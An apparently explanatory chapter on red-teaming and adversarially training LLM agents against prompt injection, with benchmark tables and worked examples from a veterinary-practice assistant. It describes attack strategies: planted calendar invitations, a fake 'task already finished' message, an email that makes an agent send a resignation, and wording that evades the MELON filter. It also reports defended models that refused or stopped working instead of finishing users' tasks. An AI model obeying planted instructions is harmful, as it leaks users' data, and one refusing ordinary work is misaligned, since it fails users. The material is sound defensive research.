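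A model that learns to attack can find weaknesses that a fixed set of test prompts misses. In a case from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a user asks an agent to open a recipe for blueberry scones, and the web page contains an instruction to transfer $500. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, ignored the original instruction. After 20 rounds of training, an attacking model found a wording that worked. That wording failed against a version of Llama that the researchers had trained on an agent's own failures, though this was only one case. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a similar gap on a larger model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to resist planted instructions. Prewritten attacks never succeeded, but a learned attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time.

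### How the loop works

For the practice's assistant, the loop would run as follows:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as getting the assistant to email the week's appointments to a stranger, and writes several versions of a planted instruction.
2. A simulator puts each version into the data that the assistant reads while it works on a receptionist's request.
3. A program checks what the assistant did. The attack reward is 1 if the assistant carried out the planted task and 0 if it didn't.
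4. The training software makes the attacking model more likely to write the versions that scored above average and less likely to write the others.
5. Each successful attack goes into a collection, and the developer trains the assistant's model on that collection.

In step 4, the software usually scores each version by subtracting the group's average reward from the version's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If one version in 16 works, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful version scores about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If none works, every version scores zero and the attacking model learns nothing from the group.

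The developer also needs a reward for the defender. He and colleagues use

defence reward = *U* × (1 − *I*)

where *U* is 1 if the assistant completes the user's task, and *I* is 1 if it completes the injected one. An assistant that lists the day's appointments and sends no email gets 1. It gets 0 if it lists them and also sends the email, and 0 if it notices the planted instruction and stops working. Refusing is a good response to a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker, but here the receptionist has done nothing wrong and still needs the schedule.

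Developers train the defender in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer records what the model does with clean data, adds a planted instruction to the data, and trains the model to take the recorded actions anyway. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a mixture of attacked and clean tasks, and training makes the actions that earned the defence reward more likely. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't show the model what to do once it departs from the recorded actions. Reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on its own actions, but that feedback is a single number for a task that may take many steps.

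### Two attackers that learn

Against a strong defence, almost every attack fails, so the attacking model has very few successes to learn from. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that the model then copies the few phrasings that happened to work. Its outputs grow more alike until it stops finding new attacks.

Their system, PISmith, counters this with a bonus for varied output. The bonus is largest when no attacks work and shrinks steadily to a small base value as the average reward approaches a threshold. PISmith also weights rare successes more heavily in training, up to fivefold in one setting. An earlier system, RL-Hammer, deals with the shortage of successes by training against a defended and an undefended model together, since some early attacks succeed against the undefended one.

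Researchers built both systems to test defences, and PISmith had the higher success rates in Yin and colleagues' experiments. A developer choosing one for adversarial training would naturally pick PISmith, assuming that an attacker that succeeds more often produces better training examples.

### Does a stronger attacker produce a stronger defender?

To test that assumption, He and colleagues ran both attackers against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B (Llama-8B), on 560 pairs of a user task and an injected task. They then trained each model on each collection of attacks, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning.

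They tested the resulting models on 40 combinations from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that the models hadn't trained on. ChatInject uses prewritten text that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, use a language model to keep rewriting an attack based on how the target responds, for up to about 250 attempts. The worst-case ASR in the table is the highest of the three success rates.

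| Model | Attacker | Training tasks compromised | Attacks collected | Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | Worst-case ASR after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

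PISmith compromised more training tasks on both models and collected more attacks, but its data produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning, where PISmith's data did slightly better.

Each of the 40 test tasks counts for 2.5 percentage points. The large gap, for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, is 19 tasks against 11. The other three gaps are one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. So the experiment is a good reason for developers not to choose an attacker by its success rate alone, but weak evidence that a more successful attacker makes the defender worse. For Llama-8B, it isn't clear how much reinforcement learning helped, because the genetic search succeeded against the undefended model on only 17.5% of the same tasks, though the worst case also counts ChatInject.

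### The same trick in new words

He and colleagues think the extra successes came mostly from using the same few strategies on more tasks. For example, an attack might claim that the receptionist's request is already finished and that a new task comes next. Once that works, the attacking model can collect reward by repeating it with different names, addresses and phrasing. A defender trained on 7,000 versions of one trick may learn to resist it very well but remain vulnerable to others.

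PISmith and RL-Hammer both discourage repetitive attacks, but they judge repetition by wording. PISmith's bonus for variety shrinks as soon as attacks begin to succeed. RL-Hammer can reward attacks whose text differs from the rest, but its developers found that the attacking model earned this reward by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start.

The remedy in PIPETTE is to reward new strategies instead of new wording. Its attacker, PIPETTE-Red, keeps a dictionary of the strategies it has already used. A small language model first describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers, the columns of a matrix *X*, and looks for 32 basic strategies, the columns of *D*, that can be combined to reproduce them. It does this by minimising

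½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where Γ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reproductions. The second penalises descriptions that draw on many strategies at once, and α sets how heavily.

When a new attack arrives, a larger language model grades how well the closest dictionary entries explain it, on a scale that the software converts to a number *E* between 0 and 1. The attacker then receives, in addition to the ordinary attack reward,

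coverage reward = *S* × (1 − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if the attack succeeded. A reworded version of the "already finished" trick has an *E* near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A successful attack that disguises itself as an item on a to-do list, if the dictionary has nothing like it, earns nearly 1. Failed attacks earn no coverage reward, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense. Every 25 training steps the software rebuilds the dictionary with the new strategies and keeps the old ones, which stops the attacker from returning to an abandoned trick for easy reward.

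PIPETTE-Red compromised more training tasks than the other two methods, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B, and its attacks also produced the strongest defenders. The worst-case attack success rate on Qwen3-4B was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 10.0% and 5.0% on Llama-8B. Evidently, a high attack success rate during training does not weaken the defender if the successful attacks are varied.

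To check the explanation, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes and measured how well they explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or drifted down, and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. The researchers haven't compared the grader's scores with human judgements, and PIPETTE-Red was trained to do well on the same kind of score. PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), which may account for some of its advantage. Training on equally large samples from all three collections would show how much.

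### What the training costs in ordinary work

Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower worst-case ASR than reinforcement learning for every model and every collection. But an assistant that does less also gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so the table shows how many of 97 tasks each model completed with no attack present.

| Model | Attacks from | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
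|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 60 | 58 | 57 |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 39 | 25 | 16 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 39 | 34 | 29 |

In the worst case, Llama-8B's useful work fell by more than half. A model trained on attacks may learn to stop at any text phrased as a command, but plenty of honest text is phrased that way, such as a pet owner's note that reads "Please call me before the operation."

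The defence reward also gives the same score to two mistakes that need opposite corrections. A model gets 0 whether it obeys the attacker's planted instruction or ignores it but stops before finishing the user's task.

PIPETTE's own training method, PIPETTE-Blue, adds two things to the reward. First, the model learns to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves a goal that the user set. Second, the software gives credit to individual tokens. During training the developer knows which text is planted, so the software can calculate how likely the model would be to write each token if it had been told to ignore that text, and if it had been told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely in the first case gain credit, and tokens that are more likely in the second lose it.

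With these additions, Qwen3-4B completed 63 ordinary tasks and Llama-8B completed 40, so neither lost utility. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. The defence reward alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the full method cut it to 1.4%. Most of the resistance to this attack therefore came from the defence reward and the collection of attacks. The additions improved usefulness more, raising the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

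### Comparison with filters and CaMeL

He and colleagues compared the complete system with defences that leave the model unchanged, including the filters PromptGuard and PIGuard, and CaMeL, which separates the user's instructions from untrusted data. The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B against five prewritten attacks on AgentDojo.

| Defence | ASR | Users' tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
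|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The biggest difference is in the middle column. When a filter flags an invitation, it throws away all of it, including the appointment time the receptionist asked for. The trained model can ignore the planted line and still read the time.

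The table is less informative about security, because none of these attacks adapts to the defence. A more cleverly worded attack can't add an action to CaMeL's fixed plan, but it might defeat PIPETTE, because PIPETTE's protection depends on what the model has learned. A fair test would let attackers search for weaknesses in both. CaMeL also completed 56 of 97 ordinary tasks here, nearly twice as many as the adapted version did in the SecureClaw test.

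PIPETTE was tested against two adaptive attacks in a comparison with other trained models. Under the stronger attack, a genetic search, PIPETTE lowered the ASR from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Rival training methods reached 12.5% on Llama-8B and 30% on Qwen3.6-27B. On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under this attack from 97.5% to 90%.

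These results are promising, but they come from a preprint with a limited test. The 40 tasks were hard to defend, since prewritten attacks had already succeeded on all of them against undefended Qwen3-4B. But the model writing the attacks had only about 4 billion parameters (the numerical weights that a model learns), and the researchers didn't tell it how PIPETTE works. An attacker could use a frontier model and give it the paper. PIPETTE also attacks the model only before training it, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates.

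### Gemini and Atlas

Google DeepMind used a similar loop on a commercial model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explain how they prepared the training data for Gemini 2.5. They wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools and handles private information. They then ran several automated attacks and used the results to generate thousands more attacks. To get good answers, they added a warning to each prompt and kept only the answers in which Gemini ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They trained the model on these answers and also used reinforcement learning.

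The training attacks targeted an email tool and others, but not the calendar tool, which the researchers saved for testing. In both tests, the attacker tries to obtain a passport number. TAP and actor-critic write attacks in ordinary language, while beam search adds strings of random-looking tokens.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
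|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. Resistance to the random-looking strings carried over to the calendar, but resistance to TAP hardly did. The two versions of Gemini differ in many ways besides this training, so the table can't show exactly how much the training contributed. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made the ordinary-language attacks harder to stop, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's better.

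Before running these tests, the researchers had tried 1,799 prompts with attacks built for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

In the hardest case, the simplest defence in the report worked better than adversarial training. A warning placed after the untrusted data, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0's calendar test from 100% to 10.8%. For Gemini 2.5, which had adversarial training, the rate was 94.6% without the warning and 6.2% with it. But a product can't always use such a warning, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information, as when the receptionist sends the schedule to a visiting vet. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their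 simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and may do worse against longer attacks. They consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

They report no noticeable loss of general ability, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That score is weak evidence about agents, because the losses in the PIPETTE experiments appeared in tasks that required several steps and tools.

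OpenAI built its loop for the Atlas web browser's agent, which can click and type on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacking model can test a draft attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns all of the target agent's actions and reasoning, which the attacking model uses to revise the draft. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

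In one attack it found, a planted email tells the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the resignation instead. Some attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that hadn't appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, focusing on those that currently succeed, and released it to all Atlas users. The blue team also uses attack records to improve monitoring, the model's standing instructions and other safeguards, and can add techniques seen in real attacks to the loop. But OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update or measure publicly how varied its attacks are, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent improved.

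OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. The headline of Nolan's Fortune report, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), quotes experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". Other developers have also adopted adversarial training. He et al. cite Microsoft's 2026 report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as an example.

### Training both sides at once

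In a single pass, the attacker practises against a target that never changes, so a trick that works once keeps working. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a system for jailbreaks that trains both sides together, with one model playing both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. As the defender, it answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

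A separate model judges the exchange. The defender gains by giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The attacker can therefore win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, which keeps the defender from refusing everything.

The main change is that an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it, so the attacker has to look for another. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using one tactic. When both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. He and colleagues found the same lack of variety in prompt injection attacks. Self-RedTeam reduces the problem without a dictionary of strategies.

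The defender also improved. On a set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before training. Training on fixed attacks cut this to 50.5%, and joint training cut it to 37.2%. The model trained on fixed attacks was nearly perfect against its training examples, but much of that skill didn't transfer to new ones. Joint training without the additional supervised examples took 44 to 48% longer than the equivalent training on fixed attacks, because it also had to generate new attacks.

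Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the judge will rate every answer as safe. This is because the defender can always refuse, which scores zero in the proof, so it would do better by refusing any prompt that pushed its score below zero. The researchers acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach this equilibrium exactly. Even at equilibrium, a harmful answer that the judge misses would count as safe.

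After joint training, the models were still vulnerable to X-Teaming, an automated attack that works over several turns of conversation. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66% against Qwen2.5-14B and from 88% to 80% against the 7-billion-parameter version.

Joint training could also find the weaknesses that PIPETTE's single pass misses, because the attacker always faces the latest version of the defender. But He and colleagues point out that repeated rounds are difficult, because an attacker starting from scratch against a model PIPETTE has hardened may succeed too rarely to learn anything. Self-RedTeam partly avoids this problem by letting the two sides start together and improve gradually. Its results for jailbreaks may not carry over directly to prompt injection, where the defender has to finish the user's task and can't safely refuse. Liu and colleagues mention one project that has applied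 joint training to prompt injection, using a population of models instead of one that plays both roles.

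## How to test whether a fix holds

Suppose the vendor of the veterinary practice's assistant retrains its model to ignore instructions in calendar invitations. The red team's invitation worked in 12 of 40 attempts before the retraining and in none of 40 afterward. The vendor has run the easiest of three tests, a *replay* of the original attack. A pass shows that the retrained model resists this invitation, but it may not resist any other attack.

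In the second test, the red team tries variants of the attack, like those the vendor used to find its cause. A pass shows that the fix works against more than one wording, but only across the variations the testers thought to try. In the third test, an attacker who knows how the fix works looks for a way around it. If a skilled attacker tries hard and fails, the vendor has much stronger evidence that the fix holds, though not proof.

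Replays and prepared variants are *static* attacks, because the testers write them before seeing how the repaired system responds. Attacks can be *adaptive* in two ways, and a capable attacker uses both. A *defence-aware* attack uses knowledge of the repair, for example to exploit something it doesn't check. An *iteratively revised* attack can start from any text, which the attacker keeps changing based on the target's responses.

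### From 11% to 81% on the same model

A model that resists old attacks may still be easy to attack in new ways. An early demonstration is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (first published in January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI staff used AgentDojo to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

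CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was written for. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and chat environments.

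CAISI also tested repeated attempts at five attacker goals. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program on the user's computer, so the average is a poor guide to the likely damage. The testers often succeeded in running the malicious program, and a blue team would want to deal with that first.

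### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The four kinds of defence were extra instructions in the prompt, training on attacks, filters, and checks that rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. In all the researchers' automated attacks, a program proposes attacks, scores the results, and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. One version used calculations on the model's internals to guide the changes. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. In the third, the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries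 to the target per scenario. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

The table gives results for seven defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The static attack is a standard template from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static ASR | Search attack ASR | Median queries to first success |
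|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

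PIGuard and MELON did not solve the problem, although a buyer who looked only at the static column would think they had. The last column understates how much harder PIGuard made the attacker's work, because the median leaves out scenarios that the attack never broke. But the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it.

Tests of MELON show how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to planted text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence. When the researchers gave it a description of MELON, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

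People did better than automated attacks. In all 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because there were hundreds of them and one success was enough. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%. Most human attempts failed, and only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An organiser could truthfully report either that the defence showed strong resistance or that somebody got past it.

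Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs, because planted text can't change such a system's plan, so their attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. *AutoDojo* (2026) likewise describes CaMeL as immune to reworded attacks if its policies are correct. A useful test of such a system therefore has to attack the policies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving the attacker the policy and letting them try to falsify the labels that record where data came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action.

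### How developers of defences have responded

One of the 12 defences was Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate. The revised paper, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), reports better overall security than an earlier method against static attacks and one adaptive attack, GCG. It calls the work an initial step, not a solution.

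GCG is a fairly weak attack on agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that it succeeded 24.1% of the time against a small open model, compared with 45.2% for the rewriting attack TAP. *SecOPD* (2026) reports an even larger difference between attacks on Meta-SecAlign, using another benchmark. Static attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, a "basic adaptive" attack 5.5%, and the trained attacker PISmith 94.0%. An adaptive attack can therefore be a weaker test than a fixed list of attacks.

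Some newer defences hold up better. PISmith succeeded only 9.0% of the time against the defence proposed in *SecOPD*, though the developers ran this test themselves. *SpanGuard* (2026) compares its defence with AttriGuard under two search attacks. The first attack succeeded 12.9% of the time against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard, while the second never succeeded against SpanGuard but succeeded 19.4% of the time against AttriGuard. Each defence looks better under one of the attacks, so a developer should report the worst result as well as the average.

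*RAISED* (2026) also tested its defence against PISmith, but the attack never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. This was the right decision, because zero successes can mean either that the defence works or that the attack isn't working properly.

### What zero successes can show

The vendor's result of zero successes in 40 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

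*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 attempts, the limit is about 7%. If the true rate were 7% and the stranger sent the invitation to 1,000 practices, about 70 would leak their schedules. For large *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so the vendor would need about 300 failed attempts to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The limit holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks that the vendor is worried about. The second condition is harder to meet, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found with recent models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They set up 100 simulated scenarios in which planted text was meant to make an agent take an unrelated action, such as recording somebody's blood pressure when its task was to book a tutor. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and built on one another's best attempts.

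When the attacking agents ran on any of three Gemini Flash models, they broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts each. By the formula, the true share of vulnerable scenarios should be below 3%, but that bound applies only to these weaker attackers. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within the full 320.

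These results show that anyone reporting a clean test should name the attacker and the number of attempts, but the rates don't predict how often criminals will succeed. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections outside the model. They also chose mostly harmless goals, because a model may refuse a dangerous action even when it would otherwise have obeyed the planted text.

Understanding how a fix works can sometimes justify more confidence than the number of attacks it has blocked. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The formula would put the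 upper limit on the filter's failure rate at 0.02%, but it doesn't strictly apply because the attacker learned from each failure. However, engineers can read the filter's code and work out what it would miss, which they can't do with a model's weights.

### Keeping the tests for the next version

A fix that works today may stop working when the developer updates the model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a 2026 comparison of two Claude models, found that one could be more robust than the other for some kinds of harm and less robust for others, a pattern no one could have predicted from the version numbers. Blue teams therefore keep a *regression suite*, a set of tests they rerun after every change.

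The test suite should include every confirmed finding, along with some variants and the rule for counting a success, and any attack that got past an earlier repair. Each attack needs several runs, as in triage. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the same models, many failed the second time. With nine runs of the calendar invitation attack, an assistant that had lost its repair would pass only 4% of the time.

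The suite also needs ordinary tasks, because a model can pass every attack test by becoming useless. Chen and colleagues found that an earlier training method, which always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last. On AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, so the model could return an empty answer. Llama 3.3 70B trained this way had an ASR of 0% but completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. When the researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning, the model completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks with an ASR of 1.9%, so attack tests alone would have favored the first version.

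The ordinary tasks in the test suite should include honest text that resembles an attack, such as the pet owner's note asking the vet to call before the operation. Testers should record refusals separately from cases where the model resisted the attack and finished its task. In the comparison with Opus 4.8, much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to adaptive attacks came from refusing to engage.

A test suite becomes less useful as developers learn to stop the attacks in it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. The standard attack is still worth running to check that a known weakness hasn't come back, but passing it is no longer evidence of general security. A suite can also miss new functions. CAISI had to add tasks to AgentDojo for running downloaded programs,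 stealing files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails, and the agent often obeyed the attacker in all three.

One remedy is to collect new attacks regularly. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues studied, held at least six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Another way to test a fix is to withhold some attacks from the engineers who train the model. If they train on the whole suite, a perfect score may mean only that the model has learned those examples. The withheld part should contain whole strategies or tools, because a reworded copy of a training example is too easy. Google DeepMind, for example, kept its calendar tool out of Gemini's training attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software without most of the attack texts and offer to run the full set on request.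 Once engineers have studied and repaired the model's failures on a withheld attack, that attack is no longer a fair test. They can then add it to the training data, and the red team has to supply a replacement.

### Should the vendor release the repair?

Suppose the suite shows that a new version of the veterinary assistant has cut the ASR from 20% to 2% but lowered benign utility from 90% to 80%. Ordinary tasks are far more common than attacks. If the assistant receives 10,000 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, 18 fewer attacks will succeed, but 1,000 more ordinary tasks will fail.

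To compare the two, the vendor needs to know how common attacks are and what each kind of failure costs. If a failed task costs $2 of a receptionist's time and a leaked schedule costs $500, the repair costs $2,000 per 10,000 tasks and saves $90 per attack. The vendor should release the repair if practices face more than about 22 attacks per 10,000 tasks.

That answer depends on the 2% success rate, which may come from static attacks. If attackers who know the repair would succeed 15% of the time, compared with 20% against the old version, the repair saves only $25 per attack. The vendor would then need more than 80 attacks per 10,000 tasks to justify the repair, so at 50 it should keep looking for a better one. The third kind of test could therefore reverse the decision.

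The vendor also needs to account for how many tests it ran. If 2 of 100 attacks on the new version succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. With 100 separate ordinary tasks on each version, the true loss of utility could be anywhere from near zero to about 20 percentage points.

The vendor may also miss an easy compromise if it looks only at averages. If most of the lost tasks are emails to laboratories, it could turn the repair on only for practices that don't send any. If a successful attack could delete patient records, $500 is far too low, and the vendor should probably switch off that function while it works on the repair. It should also compare the new version with other repairs, such as limiting outgoing email to approved addresses, which might stop the leak with fewer lost tasks.

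### Measuring what an attack costs

Some security engineers would judge a fix by how much effort and money an attacker needs to get past it. They argue that no test can prove a system is secure, and that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. But attackers have limited time and money, and most will give up when an attack takes more than it is worth to them. Testers can measure at least part of what an attack takes, in queries, hours or dollars. On this view, developers should try to make attacks harder and more expensive, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend.

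The number of queries an attack needs can reveal differences that its success rate doesn't show. The search attack eventually broke Meta-SecAlign in 96% of scenarios and the undefended Llama model it was built from in all of them, but the training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. This improvement is real but small, since a script can send 37 queries in minutes.

The third premise is the weakest. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large resources and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They point out that human and automated attempts aren't comparable, because people write fewer and often better ones. Breaking a defence also takes less effort as attackers get better models, so an estimate of that effort from last year may be far too high today. In the DeepMind tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 73 of 100 scenarios when the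 attacking agents ran on the same model, but in only 34 when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, with 150 attempts per scenario in both cases.

A more basic objection is that once somebody publishes a working attack, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort. The evidence partly supports this. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. An attack that beats a strong model is therefore likely to work widely, but an attacker can't easily practise on a weak model and then break into a strong one.

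Publishing an attack also informs defenders, who may be able to block close copies within days. Copying therefore costs least before the fix reaches customers, and the cost stays low for models already downloaded. Cost is a useful measure if testers report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of reusing it. An attack that costs $5,000 to find is a poor investment against one veterinary practice. If the same attack works on 1,000 of the vendor's customers, it costs $5 per practice, and the vendor has to compare the $5,000 with what an attacker could gain from all of them before the fix arrives.

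## Exercises on live systems: detection, response and containment

A regression suite measures how well a product resists attack, but not whether anyone would notice a successful attack or how quickly they could stop it. A red team can test this only by attacking a running system while its defenders are at work.

Suppose the vendor of the veterinary assistant, which now serves 5,000 practices, wants to test its two security analysts. A few practices agree to take part. Sometime in the next month, an outside red team will send these practices calendar invitations with hidden instructions, and the analysts won't know when.

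### What the defenders can see

The analysts have four main sources of information, and each has gaps.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alerts | Text that resembles a known attack | An attack in unfamiliar wording |
| Account patterns | One customer trying dozens of jailbreaks | A stranger who attacks by invitation and has no account |
| Agent action logs | An email to an address the practice has never used | Harm that needs no action, such as leaving a surgery out of a summary |
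| Network traffic | A connection to an unknown outside computer | Misuse of a service that the agent is allowed to reach |

After the exercise, the vendor compares the red team's record with the analysts' notes. Suppose the analysts recognised two of the attack's five steps, a detection rate of 40%. The attack began at 9 a.m. on Monday, an analyst recognised it at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and the analysts had switched off the assistant's email by 5 p.m. The time to detect was 30 hours, and the time to contain was another two. If the red team already had the schedules by noon on Monday, containing the attack within two hours of detecting it was too late to prevent the leak.

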